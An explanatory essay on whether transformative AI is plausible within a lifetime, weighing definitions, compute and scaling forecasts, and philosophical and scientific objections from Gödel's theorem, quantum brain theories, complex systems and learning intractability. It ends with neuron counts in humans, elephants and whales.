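# Is transformative AI within a lifetime plausible? The evidence from scaling, the brain and past limits

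## The claim and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody has built it. The argument that people alive today could see it starts from the brain, a physical object that does its work with a finite amount of computation. Proponents say that engineers can build machines with comparable computing power, and that AI systems have so far become more capable as their builders gave them more computing power.

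The idea is decades old. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether questioners could tell its written answers from a person's. Starting in the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared estimates of the brain's computing power with the falling price of hardware. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized that comparison, and in 2005 he forecast human-level AI by 2030.

### What counts as transformative

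The definition by effects comes from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the rough version above and then a more detailed one, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
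- It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- It could itself be the driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Transformative AI doesn't have to be conscious or have the full set of human abilities. This distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology enough to be transformative, even if it were very bad at much that people do easily. Karnofsky expected that an AGI would very probably be transformative too.

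Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, instead reserve "transformative" for AI that eventually outperforms people in all economically valuable tasks, which is much closer to AGI. A date given under one definition does not necessarily apply under the other.

The size of the change is also easy to underrate. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, probably because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the original industrial revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. He added that the effects could lag, just as the industrial revolution may already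 have been bound to transform the world by 1810, when most of the transformation had yet to happen.

Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, told Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that she counts AI as transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then grow roughly 30% a year and double every two and a half years instead of every 25. In Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she explained the factor of ten by comparison with the industrial revolution, before which growth ran at about 0.1% a year and after which it ran at about 1%. Statisticians could check whether AI had met her definition. It is narrower than Karnofsky's, since AI could transform the world through surveillance or weapons without making the economy grow any faster.

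"Within a lifetime" means within the remaining life of a young adult today, so by roughly the 2080s (someone who is 20 in 2026 turns 80 in 2086). Many forecasters use 2100 instead, which allows about 15 more years.

### Networks, training and very large numbers

Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns one set of numbers, which might encode a photograph or a sentence, into another, which might encode a label or the next word. The calculation passes through layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength. These strengths make up most of the network's parameters, and the size of a model means its number of parameters.

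The parameters start out random, and training sets them. Karnofsky's 2021 series of posts, *Forecasting transformative AI*, uses the example of a network learning to tell dogs from cats. The network receives a million labelled photographs, and after each one the training program adjusts the parameters a little to make the right answer more likely on similar pictures. Language models learn in much the same way by predicting the next word of a text. Running the finished network is called inference. Producing one answer takes far less compute than training, although a model that reasons at length before it replies uses more inference compute than one that answers at once.

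A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in the whole training process, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of FLOP performed each second. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is about 10^15 FLOP/s, with wide error bars. A machine running at that speed would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP and about 32,000 years to perform 10^27.

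### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. Brains are physical systems, and human-level performance needs no special substrate, that is, no property of biological tissue that digital computers cannot reproduce.
2. The computing power that such performance needs is attainable.
3. More computing power reliably buys more capability.
4. The things that AI systems still fail at are not permanent limits.
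5. Systems that were capable enough would change society greatly, and fast.

Numbering the premises has a good precedent in Chalmers (2010), who argued in *The Singularity* that it shows exactly what an opponent has to deny and what else that denial would commit them to. His own case for human-level AI had three premises: (1) the human brain is a machine; (2) we will have the capacity to emulate it, meaning to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour; and (3) if we emulate it, there will be AI. The philosopher J. R. Lucas disputed the first premise, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose disputed the second. John Searle and Ned Block disputed the third, on the ground that an emulation might behave like a mind without having one. Chalmers could set their objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. Defining transformative AI by its effects allows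 the same reply, because a system with no inner life could still transform an economy.

The claim that transformative AI is possible depends almost entirely on premise 1. If brains work through physical processes that a computer can reproduce, then a machine could do what brains do, even if it were absurdly expensive and a thousand years off. This does little to settle the date, as Chalmers made explicit by using "before long" in his argument to mean "within centuries".

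Getting from there to "within a lifetime" requires the other four premises. Computing power has to become affordable, more of it has to produce more capable systems, and those systems have to overcome today's failures. This can take decades, and it can still happen if progress is poor in some of them. Premise 5 is also needed, because without it the argument supports capable machines but not transformation.

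The claim "within a few years" depends on the same four premises in a much stricter form. Computing power must keep growing with little or no interruption, methods close to those researchers already have must fix the remaining failures, and firms and governments must put the results to use quickly. One can therefore accept the first two claims and reject this one, as Chalmers did. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

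All five premises concern what people will be able to do. A nuclear war or a decision to stop developing AI could prevent the outcome without making any of the first four false. Chalmers called such things "defeaters" and stipulated their absence, which is reasonable in a philosophical argument but not in a forecast.

### Hammond's version

Samuel Hammond makes nearly the whole case in a short essay, *Why AGI Is Closer than You Think* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He argues on general grounds that one should expect AGI soon, and deliberately doesn't list impressive test scores or offer a plan for building it. He concludes that systems able to emulate people on most tasks are plausible this decade and probable within 15 years, by about 2038.

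For premise 1, he treats the brain as an existence proof that a search process can find general intelligence, since blind evolution produced it. He also says there is overwhelming evidence that brains work on the same principles as deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). This claim is much stronger than the argument needs, since a machine could match human performance by quite different means. For premise 3, he points to the chimpanzee, whose brain is a third the size of ours and has a very similar structure. As for present failures, he thinks people overrate human intelligence, largely because they are poor at predicting one another, and so imagine a wider gap between humans and machines than there is.

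The dates come from a forecast called the Direct Approach, by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI. Training a language model reduces its cross-entropy loss, a measure of error, and the lower the loss, the more text a judge needs to tell the model's writing from a person's. The forecast uses scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict this loss from a model's size, data and training compute, to estimate how much compute would make a machine-written scientific paper indistinguishable from an expert's. The baseline estimate was on the order of 10^32 FLOP, or 100,000 times 10^27. Barnett and Besiroglu regard it as an upper bound, because a model could at some point learn more efficiently from direct feedback on the task than by imitating people. Combining this estimate with projections of hardware, spending and better algorithms gave a median date of 2036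 for transformative AI, with 2029 as the single most likely year.

Mathematicians have proved that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, and Hammond is willing to call the brain a function. He grants that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, and he relies on the scaling laws to argue that training could feasibly find it. He gives almost no argument for premise 5, taking it as evident that an efficient emulator of human beings would transform the economy. He is probably right about the eventual effect, but this leaves open how fast it would come.

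### Two things people mean by "scaling"

Hammond writes that scale, "not radically new architectures", is the primary barrier to AGI. His figures cover more than pure scaling, which is the same method with more computing power, parameters and data. They also include algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that lower the compute needed for a given result. He reports that the compute used to train milestone models was growing 4.2-fold a year, and that algorithmic progress was doubling effective compute about every nine months. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. A doubling every nine months is a factor of about 2.5 a year, so on these figures effective compute was growing more than tenfold a year, with pure scaling supplying a factor of 4.2.

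*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes this as two lines on a graph. One is the compute that AGI would require, which falls with new ideas. The other is the size of the largest training run, which rises with better hardware and bigger budgets. AGI becomes trainable where the lines cross. Critics who say that "scaling will not get us there" often mean that more compute would not be enough with current methods. Defenders who say that it will are usually assuming that methods will improve too, so the two sides may not disagree.

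The distinction matters most for the common objection that AI needs some fundamentally new approach. Karnofsky accepts that it might. But for the objection to defeat a forecast over several decades, researchers would have to be unable to make the missing breakthroughs in that time, even with plenty of money and talent aimed at the problem. This seems a good answer when the claim is about a lifetime, but it is a poor one when the claim is about the next few years, because nobody can count on a breakthrough by a given date.

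Factors other than computing power could also be bottlenecks. In the 1990s, Minsky, Kurzweil and others reasoned that AGI would come when a computer as powerful as the brain was cheap, so they tended to predict it for between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks they left out the cost of finding the right program to run on that computer. Her own forecast includes an estimate of that cost, but she concedes that suitable data and training environments might still be lacking when the compute is affordable.

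### Who has to prove what

Many people first respond that the claim is too strange to take seriously. Karnofsky says in *Forecasting transformative AI* that he reacted this way himself, and he tries to make the reaction testable. He suggests that people who call a claim "too wild" have in mind some simple way of looking at things that makes it very unlikely. That gives a prior, a probability to start from before looking at the details, and one can ask how low the prior really is. He put the odds of AI that could automate essentially all the work of advancing science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

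One such prior uses only the record of failure so far. Suppose people have tried for N years without success, and that at the outset every possible yearly chance of success seemed equally likely. Laplace's rule then puts the chance of success within the next m years at m/(N + m + 1). Counting from 1956, when AI research is conventionally said to have begun, N was 65 in 2021, and the formula gives 15/81, or about 19%, by 2036 and 79/145, or about 54%, by 2100. *Semi-informative Priors*, an Open Philanthropy report that adapts this kind of reasoning, gives lower best guesses for AGI: 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Even a 20% prior is too high for the claim to count as outlandish. The plain form of Laplace's rule is flawed because it gives no weight to a yearly chance of exactly zero, and so treats eventual success as certain. Using it means assuming that success is possible, which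 premise 1 is supposed to establish.

Other priors are less favourable. Karnofsky also argues that this may be the most important century in history, but concedes that even a generous count of past and future centuries leaves a gap of about a hundredfold that evidence would have to close. He also takes seriously the point that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries and shows no sign of speeding up. He replies that growth accelerated over the longer run of history, though he acknowledges a dispute about whether the data show that. He says the steady growth makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier.

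In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad attacks a much stronger claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that its leading philosophical defenders, Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, base it on growth assumptions they have not supported. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, "quickly" means years or months at most, and Thorstad's principle is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He counts exponential or faster growth over a long period as an extraordinary claim, and adds that good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances.

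Thorstad argues against something narrower than transformative AI. A system that did half the world's paid work for what human workers cost would meet Karnofsky's definition without being smarter than anyone, so one can accept everything Thorstad says and still think such a system likely by the 2080s. However, his standard applies to the word "fast" in premise 5 and to Cotra's definition, because predicting a tenfold acceleration of the world economy is itself an extraordinary claim about growth.

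He also complains that people who defend the singularity keep retreating to weaker versions of the claim when challenged, a point he repeated in an interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. The complaint is fair against anyone who argues for an intelligence explosion within a few years but, when pressed, defends only the possibility of human-level machines. Someone who claimed only that transformative AI is plausible within a lifetime has not retreated, but cannot use that claim to show that an intelligence explosion is close.

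## Arguments over whether brains can do what computers cannot

The first premise of the argument is that human-level performance needs no special substrate. Its defenders reach it in three steps:

1. Physical processes, mostly in the brain, produce everything a person says and does.
2. A computer can simulate any physical process as precisely as the purpose requires.
3. So a computer that received a brain's inputs could produce the outputs that the brain would.

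Few people in this debate dispute the first step. The second is the physical Church-Turing thesis. The original thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in 1936, was about mathematics. It says that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute anything a person can compute by following a fixed mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea to nature, proposing that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary Turing machine can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a quantum computer that could.

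Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, apply Deutsch's principle to the brain before rejecting the result. The brain is a finite physical system. A closed quantum system changes over time according to U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy. A universal quantum computer could therefore simulate the brain to arbitrary precision. They first object, correctly, that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. The evidence for it is indirect. Computers can approximate the equations physicists use for matter at the scale of brains, and nobody has found a physical process that reliably computes something no Turing machine could.

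If the thesis holds, a machine could in principle match human performance, but that doesn't establish when anyone could build one, or whether they could at all. Simulating a brain might need more memory than the Earth could supply, and the programmers would have to know what to simulate.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses the theory of computation to sort objections to language models, and its categories also work for AI in general. A critic may hold that human-level performance is uncomputable, that computing it would take impossibly long, or that no system could learn it from a feasible amount of data. Only the first claim contradicts the physical Church-Turing thesis, since the other two accept that human-level AI is possible in principle and dispute only whether it is feasible.

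### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that brains can do what computers cannot comes from logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. If a system F is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G(F) that is true but that F cannot prove.

J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his premise that a machine must be "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". If a machine could reproduce all of a mathematician's reasoning, it would instantiate some formal system F and could not prove G(F). But the mathematician, who knows Gödel's theorem, can see that G(F) is true, so she is not that machine. The same reasoning applies to any other proposed machine.

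In Roger Penrose's later version of the argument, the mathematician supposes that she is the formal system F. She trusts her own methods to yield only truths, so she also trusts F′, which is F plus the supposition that she is F. She concludes that the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true. But G(F′) does not follow from F′, so she has reached a conclusion that she could not have reached if she were F. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) defends a version of this in terms of Turing machines. In it, an experimenter gives a person the specification of a machine and asks what that person would assert on the assumption that the machine computes them.

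The usual reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To assert G(F) outright, the mathematician has to know that F, the system that captures everything she can do in mathematics, is consistent. This matters because capable people do reason from inconsistent axioms. Gottlob Frege thought the basis of his system of arithmetic was secure until Bertrand Russell showed him a contradiction in it in 1902. Penrose's version has the same gap at the step where the mathematician trusts her methods to yield only truths. If she were a machine, her methods might well be sound, but she could not prove that they were.

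Turing answered that the argument works only against a machine that never makes errors, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence" (quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines*, 2009). People make mathematical mistakes and correct them, and a machine could do the same.

Even a successful Gödel argument would directly show only that people can recognise the truth of certain peculiar sentences, which is not a job AI would have to do to transform an economy. The argument would matter indirectly, as a sign that brains use some uncomputable physics, which Penrose tried to find and which might also play a part in ordinary thought.

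### Quantum effects in the brain

Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that it operates in microtubules, the protein tubes that help shape cells. On their account, parts of the microtubules in neurons enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines several configurations at once. An effect of gravity then ends the superposition in a way that no computer could reproduce, and such events produce consciousness. Their case against computers depends on this gravitational effect. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary one, but it can't compute anything that a Turing machine couldn't compute eventually. The uncomputable part has to come from a theory of quantum gravity that physicists do not yet have.

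The physicist Max Tegmark objected that the superpositions would not last. The brain is warm and wet, and collisions and electrical forces from surrounding molecules destroy superpositions, a process called decoherence. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, Tegmark estimated that decoherence would take between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds, whereas the processes relevant to thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Even the longest of these decoherence times is ten billion times shorter than the fastest of those processes.

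Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had modelled something other than their proposal. They changed his assumptions about the distance between the superposed states, the charges involved and the surrounding material, and calculated that the superpositions would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. Ordered water and a gel around the microtubules might extend this a thousandfold, to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second, which is about as long as their proposal requires. They also noted that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions decay faster as the temperature falls, the reverse of what physicists observe.

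The rejoinder undermines Tegmark's exact numbers, but without the extra shielding, its recalculated times are still too short for most neural processes, and the shielding is the most speculative part. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber disagreed with parts of the rejoinder and concluded that the Penrose-Hameroff model is incompatible with decoherence. They also rejected Tegmark's wider conclusion because they thought a different kind of quantum model of the brain could survive. Henry Stapp offered one in his reply to Tegmark, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). His theory relies on decoherence and does not use quantum computation.

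The dispute over decoherence times matters less for premise 1 than it might seem. If superpositions lasted for a tenth of a second, the brain might be a kind of quantum computer, and engineers might need quantum computers to match it at reasonable cost. Human performance would be impossible for machines only if gravity also ended the superpositions in an uncomputable way and people's abilities depended on that, and nobody has shown that either condition holds.

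### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith reject AGI without appealing to exotic physics. They are strict materialists and accept that a computer could simulate a brain if someone supplied the equations and the starting state, but they claim nobody ever will. Using the formula above would require the Hamiltonian and the initial quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

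Their general argument is that computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so a computer cannot reproduce a system's behaviour without an adequate model of it. They think nobody can obtain such a model of a complex system, by which they mean one that evolves, depends on context, stays far from equilibrium and has no fixed set of possible states. The human organism and its environment are both complex systems in this sense.

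The formal core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one sufficiently long run equals the average across all possible runs at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But over many rounds, a typical player loses an average of about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, so almost everyone drifts towards ruin.

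They apply this to machine learning, where a training program minimises a model's average error on past examples. That average reliably predicts future error only if the future examples come from the same distribution as the past ones. They argue that human life keeps producing situations outside any earlier distribution, so good results in training and testing don't guarantee good results later.

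Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied to the first edition of the book in which Landgrebe and Smith made this case. He thinks they conflate the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems with the claim that no mathematics ever could. They need the second claim but mostly give evidence for the first, and they often hedge with phrases such as "any known type" of model. They offer no proof comparable to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. They cite the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a revolution in mathematics.

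Rapaport also replies that AGI doesn't need a perfect model. He distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating it in a weaker sense, which means getting the same results by any method. An AGI only has to perform somewhere within the range of human ability, and people do that with very incomplete models of the world. He applies this to self-driving cars, for which Landgrebe and Smith demand the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. People don't drive that reliably either, and the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do.

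*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) grants that machines can partially emulate a mind, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. This analogy helps to show why imperfect models may be enough. A forecast for a particular day a month ahead is nearly worthless, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow, but the simulated weather is still realistic, with fronts and storms of the usual kinds. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon stop matching the person it copied and still write, plan and argue as well as that person does, since predicting someone's next remark is much harder than making an equally good one.

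The statistical argument also proves less than Landgrebe and Smith want, because a system can succeed without a guarantee that it will. They say themselves that human brains respond adequately to new situations without preparation, yet brains also draw only on the past, through their own experience and the history of natural selection. As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith must accept that some physical mechanism does this. They would answer that the brain does it without running a mathematical model, but that leaves open whether engineers could build or train a mechanism that works equally well without first understanding it. Landgrebe and Smith do identify a serious practical problem, since systems trained on past data can fail when conditions change, but how badly they fail has to be measured.

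### Consciousness and performance

John Searle's objection concerns understanding rather than performance. In his best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters. Searle stipulated that native speakers outside can't tell the man's answers from their own. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man follows the program and understands none of the Chinese. Searle also thought that brains are machines of a sort. His view, which he called biological naturalism, is that consciousness is a biological process that brains cause, much as stomachs digest food, and that a computer simulation of it would no more be conscious than a simulated storm would be wet.

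The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a related position, which ties consciousness to being alive, and in particular to metabolism, the constant work by which an organism keeps itself going, and the brain's regulation of the body. If he is right, no amount of computation on silicon chips would be enough to produce conscious experience. Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, and thinks people too readily assume that the two must arrive together.

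Even if both are right about consciousness, that need not limit what machines can do. Although a simulated storm leaves the ground dry, a simulated proof is a real proof, and a simulated chess move can win a real game. Rapaport similarly says that an emulation can sometimes be the real thing, particularly when the thing consists of information. Much of what would make AI transformative consists of information, such as designs, decisions, computer programs and scientific hypotheses.

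To argue from biological naturalism that computers cannot match human performance, one would have to add that people can do certain tasks only because they are conscious, and that no unconscious process could produce the same results. The second claim is hard to reconcile with ordinary physics. If computable physical causes determine how a person's muscles move, a simulation of those causes produces the same behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. Consciousness would therefore have to affect the brain in a way that a computer cannot reproduce. Penrose's theory includes such an effect. Stapp also proposes that thoughts influence the brain through quantum effects, but he would still have to show that a machine couldn't produce the same behaviour by other means.

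It is more plausible that consciousness is an efficient way to achieve flexible behaviour than that it is the only way. If so, engineers who could not create consciousness would have to find a more expensive substitute. That would delay human-level AI and raise its cost, but not make it impossible.

### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to have proved that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could handle large cases. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions, and argue that if she would fail, real engineers would too.

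In her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, she can draw samples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that responds acceptably to new situations somewhat more often than chance. If B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s is the set of acceptable ones in situation s, the program's success rate must be at least |B_s|/|B| + ε. This requirement looks very easy to meet. With 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 acceptable ones, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin that is not negligibly small.

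The proof works by reduction, showing that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, the solver receives sample inputs with yes-or-no answers and a promise that either a short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning, she could run it on these samples and check whether the resulting program beat chance. But computer scientists already knew Perfect-vs-Chance to be intractable, on standard assumptions, so she can't have such a method.

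Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that D means the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument but any distribution a computer can sample efficiently in the formal proof. The reduction works only if Dr Ingenia's method can handle every such distribution, so the theorem shows that no method can learn all of them. Computer scientists had long known that some functions are impractical to learn, and this does not settle whether human behaviour is one of them.

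He offers a good test of the proof, which is to replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would apply equally to telling bright images from dark ones. The networks succeeded because photographs have a great deal of structure and the networks' design suited it. Van Rooij's own presentation of the theorem, as Neerlandistiek (2024) reported it, included the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose an architecture.

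To repair the proof, someone would need to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that it contains something as hard to learn as the worst cases. Guerzhoy considers the suggestion that people can carry out any algorithm, so samples of their behaviour would include the outputs of unlearnable ones. He doubts that people can do this in their heads. If they used pen and paper, the data could include their intermediate steps, which might make learning much easier. He argues that nobody has proved human-level AI unlearnable, but doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable.

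Even a repaired proof would cover only learning from examples of human behaviour, not learning through trial and error on the task itself. It also would not show that human-level performance is impossible, since some process must have produced humans.

### What evolution shows

Proponents of a wider argument start from Hammond's point that blind evolution produced general intelligence. They conclude that engineers should be able to produce it too, because engineers have foresight, can copy what they find in brains, and can aim directly at intelligence.

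In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom identified a difficulty with this argument. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a billion billion, its inhabitants would find that evolution had produced them, because the other planets would have no observers. The fact that humans evolved is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. How poor depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. On some accounts it is almost no evidence about the difficulty, while on others it favours hypotheses on which intelligence evolves easily, since those imply more observers.

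Evidence from other animals largely avoids this problem. Octopuses and crows became capable problem-solvers on lineages that split from ours long ago, and human observers would exist whether or not those animals had become clever. This suggests that the steps leading to their level of intelligence were not wildly improbable. It doesn't show whether the same is true of the further steps to human language and science, which as far as anyone knows happened only once.

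Guerzhoy uses evolution to argue against those who think producing human-level language is intractable. If they also believe that physical processes produced people, he argues, they must either doubt that P ≠ NP or accept that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps with a selection effect to explain why we see it. P ≠ NP is the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method of solution. He thinks doubting it is clearly the better choice. These don't seem to be the only options, because intractability concerns how the required computation grows as problems get larger, while evolution had to find only one brain of one size, with billions of years and a planet full of organisms to do it. The search could have taken an enormous amount of computation without the problem being tractable in general or the outcome being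 exponentially unlikely.

The selection effect matters for estimating how hard human-level intelligence is to find, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that such intelligence is physically possible, because one example is enough to show that, however lucky it was. The evolutionary argument therefore strongly supports the possibility of human-level machines, provided that machines can reproduce what brains do, but it gives much weaker support to any particular date for their arrival.

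### Birds and aeroplanes

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the history of flight to argue that engineers may not need to understand the brain very well. In the 1890s a sceptic could have listed many things about birds that nobody could reproduce or explain, such as flapping, feathers, stable steering and long-distance soaring. Inventors built aeroplanes without most of these, but they did need an engine with enough power for its weight. Kokotajlo and a research assistant plotted engines' power-to-weight ratios over time and found that powered flight arrived at around the time engines matched bird muscle, so someone who had watched only that ratio would have predicted the date fairly well.

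He draws two lessons. One is that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient and mysterious designs even when a simple and wasteful one would do the job. Brains would look just as intricate if a plain neural network ten times their size could match them, so their intricacy is very little evidence that AI is hard. The other is that having more of the key resource makes the design problem easier. With engines a hundred times as powerful, even crude aircraft would have flown. He thinks larger size and longer training could likewise make neural networks easier to design.

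Anyone who objects that "brains have property X and AI doesn't" has to show that X is necessary for transformative AI, and that researchers won't find a way to supply it soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo thinks data efficiency could meet both conditions. People seem to learn from far less data than neural networks do, and if AI needs that efficiency and engineers can't achieve it, having as much computing power as a brain would not be enough.

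The most important reply is that nobody knows what the key variables are. The physics of flight let engineers connect an engine's power and weight to lift, but no comparable theory connects a quantity of computation to intelligence, and power-to-weight ratio is much easier to choose in hindsight. Flight is also a single case. A fair test would include other attempts to copy something biological, including those where engineers matched one obvious quantity and still failed for decades. Kokotajlo himself calls the comparison weak evidence. He later admitted that a simple aircraft he had sketched to illustrate his point would not have been stable, and said the mistake made him take more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are missing important insights.

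## What neuroscience has measured

Human intelligence may depend on a mechanism that evolved only in our lineage, or human brains may contain more of what other primates' brains contain. The second possibility would help the case for transformative AI, because evolution would then have produced human intelligence largely by adding more of the same, which is roughly what engineers do when they enlarge a neural network.

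### Counting neurons

Neurons are packed very unevenly, so counting them in a few small samples under a microscope can give a misleading total. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a method that avoids this problem, the isotropic fractionator, which turns brain tissue into a uniform soup. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They cut the brain into blocks and grind each block in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They stain the nuclei with a fluorescent dye, shake the liquid, count the nuclei in a tiny measured volume and scale the count up to the full volume. They then use an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons to find what share of the nuclei came from neurons.

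In 2009 Herculano-Houzel's group used this method on the brains of four men and reported an average of 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that such a small sample leaves the average uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion. Data from a second study, of five elderly women, give 61 to 73 billion.

About 16 billion of these neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives estimates of about 8 billion for chimpanzees and 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans. The human figure is uncertain here too. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of roughly 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. If the lowest average is right, humans have only slightly more cortical neurons than gorillas.

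Herculano-Houzel's main claim is that brains scale differently in primates than in most other mammals. In most mammals, a cortex with more neurons has them packed less densely, so its mass rises roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.58. In primates the power is only about 1.09. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a primate's cortex about 12 times heavier, and another mammal's about 38 times heavier. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere. On this view, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, remarkable mainly for its size.

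The human brain fits the primate pattern fairly loosely. The primate formula that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use gives about 25 billion cortical neurons for a 1,500-gram brain, more than 50% above the 16 billion researchers counted. Still, the counts give no reason to treat humans as an exception that needs a special explanation.

### Elephants and whales

African elephants have far more neurons than humans. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* puts their total at 257 billion, with 97.5% in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. An elephant's cortex is twice the size of ours but has only 5.6 billion neurons. Elephants therefore fit the theory that neuron count determines intelligence if only cortical neurons matter. That assumption is reasonable, but it could also be chosen simply because it gives the expected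 ranking.

Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has over 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human average. They used stereology, which means counting cells in thin slices and scaling up.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, who include Herculano-Houzel, think estimates of this kind are badly wrong. An earlier team had used stereology to estimate that minke whales have 12.8 billion cortical neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues ground up half of a minke whale's brain and estimated 3.2 billion for the whole cortex. They blame undersampling, because the earlier team examined only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per counting frame. The two methods roughly agree for other brain cells, which are much more common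 in a whale's cortex and so easier to sample. By the rule for hoofed mammals, the whales' closest relatives on land, a pilot whale should have only about 3 billion cortical neurons.

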